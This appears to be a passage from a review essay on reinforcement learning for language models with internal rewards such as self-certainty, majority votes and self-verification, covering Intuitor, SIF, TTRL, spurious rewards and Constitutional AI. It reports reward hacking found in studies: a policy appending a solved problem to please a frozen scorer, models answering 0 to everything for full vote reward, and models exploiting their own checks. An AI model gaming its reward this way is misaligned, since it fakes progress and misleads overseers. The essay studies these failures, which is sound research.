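Zhao and colleagues also tried to maximise self-certainty directly, by gradient ascent on the score itself. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

A derivation by Zhang and colleagues helps explain why. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, called a logit. A training step that directly increases self-certainty changes each logit in proportion to p − 1/V, where p is the token's probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With four tokens at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the changes are proportional to +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. At every position, the step raises the logits of tokens that are more likely than average and lowers the others, regardless of which token is correct.

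GRPO takes a less direct route. It treats the scores as fixed numbers, so an opening gains only if it tends to lead to more confident text than the others in its group. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, this version stayed stable. (Zhang and colleagues' proof that self-certainty training reduces entropy follows the direct route, so it says little about how quickly GRPO does so.)

The method also broke down when a frozen copy of the starting model did the scoring. Around step 100, the policy learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its average score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model scored its own responses. Zhao and colleagues concluded that live scoring prevents exploitation of the reward, but other groups have since shown in longer runs that it doesn't prevent collapse.

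### Where the early gains come from

Zhang and colleagues' experiments in *No Free Lunch* closely resembled Intuitor's, with the same 7,500 problems and the same KL coefficient. They compared self-certainty, token-level entropy and the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, which all behaved similarly. After the 20 or so steps of improvement already mentioned, some general-purpose base models fell below their starting performance. In some runs, responses suddenly became shorter at the end. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, kept improving, while instruction-tuned models gained little.

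Their most informative measurement separates right answers from correctly formatted ones. The usual score counts an answer only if the model puts it in the required box. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the counts were:

| Training step | Right and boxed | Right but not boxed | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the final total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers, and the separate entries add up to 261.)

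In the first 20 steps, the score rose by 28 problems while the number of right answers fell by two. The model had learned to box answers it could already find. In the next 20 steps, it lost 28 right answers and had no formatting errors left to fix. Intuitor's gain on the same 3B model may also have come from better formatting, though Zhao and colleagues don't report formatting and right answers separately. This effect isn't unique to confidence rewards, since training on an answer key also teaches a model the required format.

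#### Entropy and the words "but" and "wait"

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. At first, the model hesitates so much that it may run out of space before giving an answer. Rewarding confidence makes it more decisive, which helps until the model starts committing to its first idea even when that idea is wrong.

This account predicts that models with high initial entropy should gain more. To test it, the researchers made intermediate models by averaging the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

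θ_merged = r · θ_instruct + (1 − r) · θ_base

Self-certainty training clearly improved the base model, which had an entropy of 0.812, and mixtures containing 5%, 10% and 15% of the instruction-tuned parameters. The 15% mixture had an entropy of 0.489. The 20% mixture, with an entropy of 0.436, and the fully instruction-tuned model, at 0.377, gained little or nothing.

The pattern may not be due to entropy, because merging changes other things too. A model with more of the instruction-tuned parameters is probably also better at following the answer format. If most of the early gain comes from formatting, such a model has less to gain, whatever its entropy. A better test would vary entropy while holding formatting errors constant.

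The researchers also counted words that mark a turn or a justification in an argument, such as "but", "wait" and "because". Such words tend to appear where a model is uncertain what comes next, so a confidence reward discourages them. In Qwen2.5-3B, their frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.004 in the first 20 steps and to 0.002 by step 60. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps.

A model that rarely writes words like "wait" is less likely to go back and catch a mistake, so the explanation for the later decline in scores is plausible. But on Qwen2.5-3B, the largest drop in these words came while scores were still rising. The researchers think losing some of them helps but losing too many hurts. They did not test this, for example by making a late-stage model use the words again. Zhao and colleagues also found that the same 3B model wrote longer responses with more visible reasoning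 when trained with Intuitor, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decline.

### Perfect confidence, no right answers

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, ran Intuitor on three small models with half as many problems per update and about twice as many updates. On Qwen3-1.7B, mean self-certainty, the reward, rose from 55.03 at step 30 to 61.54 at step 80, while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In their run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty also rose while accuracy fell to zero, so monitoring only the reward would not have revealed the failure in either run.

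One of the paper's examples shows a milder form of the failure. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that result. At training step 20, the model solved it with a self-certainty of 93.74. (The scale is higher here because the model used different sampling settings.) At step 115, it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 and checked its list of divisors repeatedly, but still left 142 off, and its self-certainty rose to 101.60.

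Lu and colleagues also construct a small mathematical model in which accuracy must rise before it falls. The first token initially leads to a vague continuation with probability 0.80, the correct one with probability 0.19 and a wrong one with probability 0.01. The model is least confident in the vague continuation and most confident in the wrong one. Because training rewards confidence, the correct continuation first gains probability from the vague one, peaking at about 0.52. The wrong continuation grows even faster in relative terms, but it starts so low that its growth has little effect at first. It eventually takes almost all the probability, and the average reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

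The example leaves out the KL penalty and is far simpler than a language model, so it shows only that training can take such a course. But it explains why a good result after 20 steps is weak evidence about step 100. A confidently wrong way of answering may at first be too rare to notice.

#### Selecting which confidence to reward

Lu and colleagues suspected that the average was part of the problem, since a response can score highly overall while being unsure in crucial places. They sorted tokens by certainty and based the reward on one band at a time. With the most certain tenth, accuracy rose quickly and then fell steeply. With the least certain tenth, it kept more of its gains and ended at about 60%.

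Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) therefore compares responses across the whole range of self-certainty. It sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and takes ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced from the most certain to the least. One response beats another if its average self-certainty is higher in at least eight windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of its rivals, which means six out of seven in a full group of eight, and 0 otherwise. SIF excludes responses under 550 tokens. If all the remaining responses in a group get the same reward, that group doesn't change the model.

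Simpler changes to Intuitor didn't stop the decline in accuracy. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most confident responses in each group raised peak accuracy to 75.89% on Qwen3-1.7B, but accuracy still ended at 6.14%. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses left final accuracy at 15.14%.

The main comparison averages accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF figures come from the final training step, while the Intuitor and answer-key figures come from whichever saved version did best on validation problems.

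| Average accuracy (%) | Before | Intuitor | SIF | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 26.17 | 27.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 39.19 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 45.29 | 43.81 |

On both Qwen models, training with a reward that had no access to the answers worked better than training with the answer key. This doesn't show that confidence is a better guide than correctness, because training with the key is one method with its own settings, and its result doesn't set an upper limit on what correct answers can achieve. SIF also ignores short responses, which could encourage fuller reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that adding this length rule to Intuitor doesn't make it as good as SIF, but they don't report a run that combines the rule with the answer key.

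The averages also don't show a loss on GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 88.09% to 83.58% there under SIF, while it stayed at about 88% under the answer key. It improved most on harder tests such as AIME, a competition for strong school students, where its score rose from 10.00% to 17.29%.

#### Adding a second reward

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) repairs the reward by combining self-certainty with agreement among final answers, so that a response has to do well on both. The reward includes the share of samples that reached the same answer and a small bonus for putting the answer in a box.

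It matters whether the two rewards are normalised before or after they are combined, because agreement lies between 0 and 1 while self-certainty can be in the tens. Suppose three of four responses agree, with self-certainties of 20, 22 and 24, and the fourth gives a different answer with a self-certainty of 30. The agreement rewards are 0.75 for the first three and 0.25 for the fourth. If a program adds the two rewards and then normalises, the fourth response gets the highest advantage, about +1.59. If it normalises each reward first and then averages them, the fourth response gets about −0.06, and the third gets the highest advantage, about +0.29. Joarder and colleagues use the second procedure.

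They also add a penalty on changes to the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. The combined method still broke down at around step 240 without this penalty. With it, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept about 88.9% of its peak GSM8K accuracy after 340 steps, while runs with a single internal reward had fallen to 0.0%. Lu and colleagues cite this work under a title that includes the term "collapse-free". The current title uses "collapse-resistant", which fits the evidence better because accuracy still declined from its peak.

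### How much the answer key shaped the repairs

Neither repair uses correct answers to calculate its main reward, but both teams used correct answers to develop their methods. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy on the MATH test set every ten steps. The experiment that led to SIF's design compared bands of tokens by accuracy on problems with known answers. Joarder and colleagues judged ways of combining their rewards by the resulting accuracy.

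This uses far fewer human labels than marking every response. If people could tune a method once on mathematics and then apply it to fields without an answer key, they would still avoid most of the labelling. SIF offers some support for this hope. It used the same voting thresholds on all three models, and the table above reports its last step rather than one chosen afterwards for its score. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on unlabelled benchmark questions for a fixed 80 steps, and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 13.18 points.

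Results with Intuitor are less encouraging because the right settings varied between models. At 7 billion parameters, the original recipe led to severe collapse at the very start of training. Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, cut the learning rate to a third and took sixteen samples per problem, and training then ran smoothly. In their run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reported that the same model got worse under self-certainty, and in Lu and colleagues' run its score fell to zero by the end. Researchers cannot tell from the confidence reward which settings will lead to which result.

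Lu and colleagues tested their repair on mathematics and science, and Joarder and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics and code, all fields where someone could have caught a failure. Their results don't establish that the same thresholds would work in a field such as legal advice, where a collapse into fluent nonsense would be obvious but a gradual drift into confident errors might not be.

A third option is to keep some labels. The *DE-Venus* framework includes a method, TraPO, that tracks how a model's success rate changes on a small set of problems with known answers. It then relies on the majority answer to an unlabelled problem only if that problem's record looks similar. The developers report that some configurations of their framework beat full supervision with 10% of the labels. This approach reduces human marking and keeps an outside check during training.

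### When confidence tracks correctness

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. For GRPO to work, however, right answers to a problem must tend to score higher than wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated model could give all its answers to a problem the same confidence, and the reward would then provide nothing to learn from. GRPO would still work with a badly overconfident model if the model ranked its answers correctly, because GRPO ignores the overall level of confidence.

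Zhao and colleagues compared the self-certainty of right and wrong responses across MATH-500. Right responses scored higher on average, and the separation was clearest in the model trained with Intuitor. But models tend to be more confident on easy problems and also get more of them right. Pooling the problems would therefore produce a separation even if self-certainty were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones on any single problem.

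Better evidence comes from using self-certainty to choose among several answers to the same question, which is the comparison GRPO makes. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which three of their team found that self-certainty helps with this choice, and helps more as the number of candidates grows. But that work tested self-certainty for selecting answers, so it doesn't show what happens once training pushes the score up.

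Other measures of confidence may carry much less information. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) measured the probability that the base version of Llama-3.2-3B gave to its top token on GSM8K problems. Over 2,000 samples, this probability had a correlation of 0.035 with correctness, which is almost no linear relation. The study is by one independent researcher and covers one small model, and a single token's probability isn't the same as self-certainty averaged over a whole response. Still, the result shows that one can't assume a link between confidence and correctness in a new model.

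Post-training also changes calibration, in a direction that isn't always obvious. Cataneo reports an expected calibration error of 0.65 for the base model and 0.28 for the instruction-tuned one. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. It can fall because the model gets more answers right, even if the model is no better at judging which ones are right. A model that was always 90% confident would show the same drop if its accuracy rose from 25% to 62%.

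In Lu and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B run, training on confidence eventually destroyed its relation to correctness. At step 80, self-certainty was higher than when accuracy peaked, but every validation answer was wrong, so there were no right answers for it to rank above the wrong ones. It would be useful to know how early this ranking within each problem begins to fail. If it failed well before accuracy dropped, researchers might get a warning, though they would still need known answers to measure it.

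### What the training runs needed from people

People wrote the problems, and the quality of the problems mattered even without the solutions. Zhao and colleagues found that incomplete or confusing questions could push a model towards repetitive text. The model may then become more confident when inventing its own problems than when answering one it can't solve.

The researchers also wrote instructions that prevented particular failures. They told the 3B model to stop immediately after boxing its answer, which discourages it from going on to another problem, as that habit had caused trouble with the frozen scorer. They expected such wording to matter a great deal because the prompt is the model's only other signal during training.

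Intuitor's reward doesn't use labels, but its evaluation still does. Lu and colleagues needed labels to choose which saved version of an Intuitor run to use, and to discover that a model with rising self-certainty had stopped solving any problems.

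## Majority votes, and why internal rewards strengthen what is already there

Joarder and colleagues made a confidence reward last longer by also rewarding agreement among final answers. Other researchers have trained models on agreement alone, rewarding every response that gives the most common answer. When that answer is wrong, this majority-vote reward makes the model more confident in its mistake.

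He et al. argue that all internal rewards share this weakness. In their account, these rewards sharpen a model, which means they make its already likely responses even more likely. Whether this helps depends on how good those responses were.

### Training on the vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. For each question, the method samples 64 responses from the model and takes the most common final answer as the label. It then picks 32 of the responses, rewards those whose answers match the label, and updates the model with GRPO. When the question comes up again, the method takes a new vote from the updated model's responses, so the label can change.

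| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 29.1 |
| After TTRL | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 4.6 | 23.3 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
| After TTRL | 10.0 | 32.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 26.9 | 57.8 | 82.3 | 48.1 |
| After TTRL | 46.7 | 69.1 | 89.3 | 53.0 |

The first three benchmarks test mathematics, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% means about eight more correct answers. On MATH-500, TTRL scored almost as well as training on the same test questions with the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, so it did more than memorise its own majority answers.

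The trained models even beat the vote they started from. Before training, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time, according to He and colleagues. After TTRL, its single attempts were right 68.1% of the time. (They label these figures AIME 2024, but the second matches the AMC result in *TTRL*.)

Some of the gain probably came from something other than better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones and 22.3% of the hardest. If mathematics had been the main obstacle, the model should have done best on the easiest problems. Its answers to those averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many may have been cut off before they were finished. TTRL reduced the average to 624. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the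 hardest, and Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model's lack of relevant knowledge.

#### Wrong labels and correct rewards

On AIME 2024, the majority vote initially picked the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, but three of ten samples answer 7 and the rest each give a different wrong number. The vote picks 7, so three responses wrongly get a reward of 1. The others correctly get 0, so 70% of the rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and offer it as one reason TTRL works on hard problems.

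The 92% overstates how good the signal is. In the example, training makes only the answer 7 more likely. If one sample had answered 12, it would also have got 0.

The size of the majority helps identify bad labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B. Frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unpredictable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only when agreement meets strict criteria, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers.

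### Longer training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward on larger training sets and tested the model on separate competition problems. When trained on MATH or old AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly matched a copy trained with the answer key. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the copy trained with the answer key kept improving.

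When accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This gets the full reward because all the responses to a problem agree, but every advantage is then zero, so the reward no longer changes the model. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

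*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports a stranger case, in which a model still reasoned correctly but gave useless final answers. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. It also derived the right formula for the speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The vote counts only final answers, and all the model's responses agreed, so they got the full reward.

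Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stop early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- Take the votes once, from the starting model, and keep those labels. Training became much more stable and worked about as well. A constant answer no longer pays, because it matches few of the fixed labels.
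- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed collapse considerably, and accuracy reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with the answer key. Picking the problems with the largest majorities worked without any labels.

Fixed labels give only partial protection. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues kept both the labels and the responses fixed and trained on them for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three competition benchmarks dropped to zero.

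### Deriving sharpening

The training objective described in the background section is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the majority answer with probability p, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. Changing the relative probabilities of responses that earn the same reward would add to the penalty and gain nothing, so the only choice is the new probability q of the majority answer. The quantity to maximise is

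q − β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β). For rewards of any size, the same reasoning leads to a general rule, where y is a response and r(y) its reward:

best policy(y) ∝ reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by e², or about 7.39. A 55% majority has odds of 1.22, which become 9.03, so its probability rises to about 90%. This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Accuracy rises from 55% to about 90% if the majority is right, but falls from 45% to about 10% if the majority is wrong and all the other responses are right.

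Real training runs use much smaller values of β. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, which multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If only one answer earned the reward, and it started with a probability of one in a million, it would end above 99.99%. This is only a rough guide to real runs, because GRPO also rescales the rewards, but a penalty this small hardly changes where training ends.

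#### The theorem and its assumptions

He et al. prove a result about repeated voting, in which each round starts from the current model. They assume that the most common answer to a problem stays the same throughout and that every update makes it more likely. The proof needs a slightly stronger version of the second assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum above.

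Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. The model ends up giving only responses that reach that answer, in the same relative proportions as in the reference model. The theorem states that the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, but the proof establishes this rate only in the limit and only if every round reaches its optimum. In that ideal case with β = 0.5, the combined probability of the other answers would fall from 45% to about 10%, then 1.5%, then 0.2%, but real updates are slower. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) stated a similar result for majority votes earlier.

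To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

When a model trains on many problems, the first assumption often fails. If it held, the model's final accuracy would equal the accuracy of its first majority votes. TTRL did better than that on AMC, so some wrong majorities must have become right. The model that answered 0 to everything must also have changed many of its original majority answers, unless they were already 0. The theorem therefore covers neither the most impressive result nor the worst collapse. It treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one problem can change its answer to another.

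#### Confidence rewards

He and colleagues extend the argument to confidence rewards in what they call a proof sketch. If more probable responses earn higher rewards, training keeps widening the gap between the most probable response and the others. They work this out for majority votes and for a reward equal to the probability of the whole response. Self-certainty, the reward Intuitor uses, doesn't meet this condition, and they leave it for separate analysis.

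They do apply the proof sketch to average token entropy, the reward that SIRL uses, but the condition can fail there too. For example, a rare stock refusal is improbable but has low entropy. For these two rewards, the evidence for sharpening comes more from experiments than from the proof sketch.

### Rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five internal rewards. With majority votes as the reward, accuracy at first matched or beat what training on the answer key achieved, then fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy also declined slowly when the reward was self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and the two entropy rewards led to repetition.

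Tuning affected when the model collapsed more than whether it did. Under majority voting, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Using more votes, which should make the labels more reliable, made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted for a full pass through the data with 8 or fewer. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

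They conclude that collapse is inevitable, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had extensive earlier training in reasoning, kept the accuracy of its rewards above 80% throughout its run. Perhaps it would have collapsed later. Size didn't protect models, since Qwen3-4B failed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

#### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues measured these differences between models with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards that the answer key would give. A model that starts with mostly good answers should take longer to collapse. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on the answer key. Developers could therefore use a short, deliberately unstable run to choose which model to train in full. With settings that sped up collapse, the seven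 models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse, and measuring all of them took less than a fifth of the computation of the full training runs.

The paper claims that this measurement needs no correct answers, but it defines the measurement by comparing rewards with the answer key. A developer without a key could instead watch for the vote becoming unanimous, but a model can also become unanimous without collapsing, as it did in the small training sets described below. The claim about prediction is also based on only seven models.

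### One problem at a time

To see what training changes, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using the average log-probability of the response as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In 22 cases, this answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong. The changes depended on whether the highest-scoring sample was usually correct.

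The researchers then trained the model on six problems whose highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. Surprisingly, the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. But the same two had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model's confidence was already known to favour the correct answer on them. This result shows that training on mistakes can help on other problems, but not how often it does.

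#### Small training sets

The number of different training problems affects whether the model collapses. He et al. trained a model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems. It collapsed with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. The results for 32 and 512 held across three repetitions.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a few problems soon agrees with itself on each of them and then can learn nothing more from the reward. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's responses disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy way to raise the reward. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. With 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps, and with 512 the divergence was about twice as large.

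These results help to explain why TTRL is stable, since its benchmarks are small. MATH-500 is nearly as large as the 512-problem set on which training always collapsed here, but Zuo and colleagues went through MATH-500 only 10 times, compared with about 37 times for the 512 problems.

He and colleagues also picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training on these problems, none of the votes was right. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC, so a reward can raise test scores even when it reinforces the wrong answer to every training problem.

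### Gains from a random reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and assigned the rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding incorrect answers gave a gain of 24.1 points, and majority voting gave 27.1, only 5.7 points more than random rewards for this model.

They trace the effect to clipping, a limit on how much one GRPO update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The limit never restricts a token at 0.9, because a 20% increase would take it to 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push each token up about as often as down, but the limit restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so the model's existing habits become more frequent. Qwen2.5-Math,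 for example, often writes out code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

Other researchers dispute this explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two alternatives. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that strong models can improve under random rewards for reasons unrelated to clipping, and that the effect of clipping may be too small to matter. According to the review, the question is still open.

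The input matters as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the sequences came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The rewards were random in both cases, so the difference came from what the instruction elicited from the model.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated Shao and colleagues' MATH-500 experiments and found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt template. Training mostly raised its score to the level the untrained model had already reached without the template. Random rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

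This makes TTRL's results on Llama more informative than its larger gains on Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15 points on MATH-500 with majority votes, and random rewards probably wouldn't have produced that gain. But the two rewards were tested in different set-ups, and a fair test would train the same Llama model on the same questions with each. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards did help a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle.

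### Refusals under a vote

The formula also gives a rough idea of what a majority vote would do in safety training. This hypothetical example assumes that a program can sort replies into refusals and compliant answers. With β = 0.5, a model that refuses a harmful request 55% of the time would end up refusing it 90% of the time, and a model that complies 55% of the time would end up complying 90% of the time. The reward would rise by the same amount in both cases, even though people might call the first outcome alignment and the second a disaster.

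SIRL rewards confidence, measured as low entropy, instead of frequency, and the two can favour different replies. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time. Rewarding the majority reply would reduce that to about 3%. Now suppose its refusals have an average entropy of 0.477 and its compliant answers 1.161, the averages for Llama-3.1-8B in SIRL's tests. If the rewards based on these entropies stay fixed, the same formula multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(0.684/0.5), or about 3.9, which raises the refusal rate to about 50%.

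SIRL strengthens what a model does most predictably, which is not always what it does most often. In this example that is safer than a vote, because a minority of confident refusals can win. But a minority of confident compliant answers could also win.

### Is strengthening old habits enough?

The general objection to internal rewards is that they reinforce a model's existing patterns without independent evidence of which ones are good. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) raises this objection to consensus, and adds that later safeguards reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

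Strengthening an existing pattern can be very useful if the pattern is a good one, but the internal reward can't establish whether it is. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight isn't much use to someone who asks once, so training it to succeed most of the time is valuable even if it adds no new knowledge. Shen and colleagues made a similar case for refusals. TTRL's gains beyond the initial majority vote also show that strengthening some patterns can lead to new correct answers.

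A stronger reply concerns tasks that are easier to check than to solve. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The player may have to search through many expressions to find one that works, but can check any of them with a short calculation. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such puzzles, with each model judging whether its own solutions were correct.

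Both models did much better with this reward than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checks. They then recovered, and the share of puzzles it really solved kept rising. A version of the 1.7B model already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward. It is still an internal signal in the sense used here, because the model gives the score. Unlike a vote, though, it requires a new calculation whose result doesn't depend on how often the model gave that answer. A model that can add reliably can therefore reject its own most common answer.

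The evidence is encouraging, but it covers one kind of puzzle and two sizes of model, and the accuracy of the judgements settled only somewhere above 50%. Countdown also doesn't need self-verification, since a few lines of code can check a solution perfectly. Proofs in ordinary language and advice on open-ended questions are harder to check, and a model may be no better at judging them than at writing them.

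When a program can do part of the checking, it can correct the vote directly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round under TTRL, and shows that checking with tools can replace it with the right one. The tools provide evidence from outside the model without adding human labels.

### What people still supplied

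TTRL trained without an answer key, but people had written and selected its benchmark questions, most of which had a single short answer. Researchers also wrote the rule for extracting answers and tuned the settings. On AIME 2024, a poor choice of sampling temperature or batch size made training fail.

Shafayat and colleagues used correct answers to decide when to stop longer training runs. They needed only 174 labelled problems for a training set of more than 17,000. In safety training, the equivalent would be a small set of harmful and harmless requests, with human judgements of how the model should respond.

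Self-verification depended on instructions that people wrote. He et al. tried two checking prompts, and the 1.7B base model learned only with the one that told it to check the given expression and not look for a new one. They could tell which prompt had worked because they measured the results with a program that applied the puzzle's rules.

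## Models that judge their own answers

In the Countdown puzzles that He and colleagues used, a model could check its own solution with a short calculation. A model can't check advice or an explanation this way, but it can still read its answer and judge it. It may draw on knowledge that it didn't use when it wrote the answer, so its judgment could correct its habits as well as strengthen them. But the judgment may also repeat the answer's mistakes.

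### Principles instead of harm labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. The researchers wrote 16 principles. One is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

Training had two stages. In the first, a model that people had trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, usually in a harmful way. A program then asked the model to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The program repeated this four times. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

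In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. Another language model read both answers along with a principle and chose the less harmful one. The probabilities it gave to the two options, say 0.7 and 0.3, became a training label for a preference model, which then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. So the policy's reward came from a separate model rather than from its own judgment, and that model stayed fixed as the policy changed.

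The judge supplied 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and people wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests. Crowdworkers then made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the models. The paper's abstract describes the principles as the only human oversight, but that description applies, at most, to the harm labels.

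The crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. Part of the difference may come from a change in instructions. The workers who produced the older labels had often rewarded evasive answers, whereas the crowdworkers in this comparison were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. The older labels therefore reflected a goal that the researchers had since changed. Revising a list of principles is much easier than collecting new labels, which is an advantage of the method. But the comparison doesn't show that the model judged harm better than people.

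Over-optimisation occurred here too. With too much training, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judge reasoned step by step, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, so they also restricted these to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained models less extreme.

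### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They argued that a frozen reward model limits what a policy can learn, and that a model can give itself better training data as it becomes a better judge.

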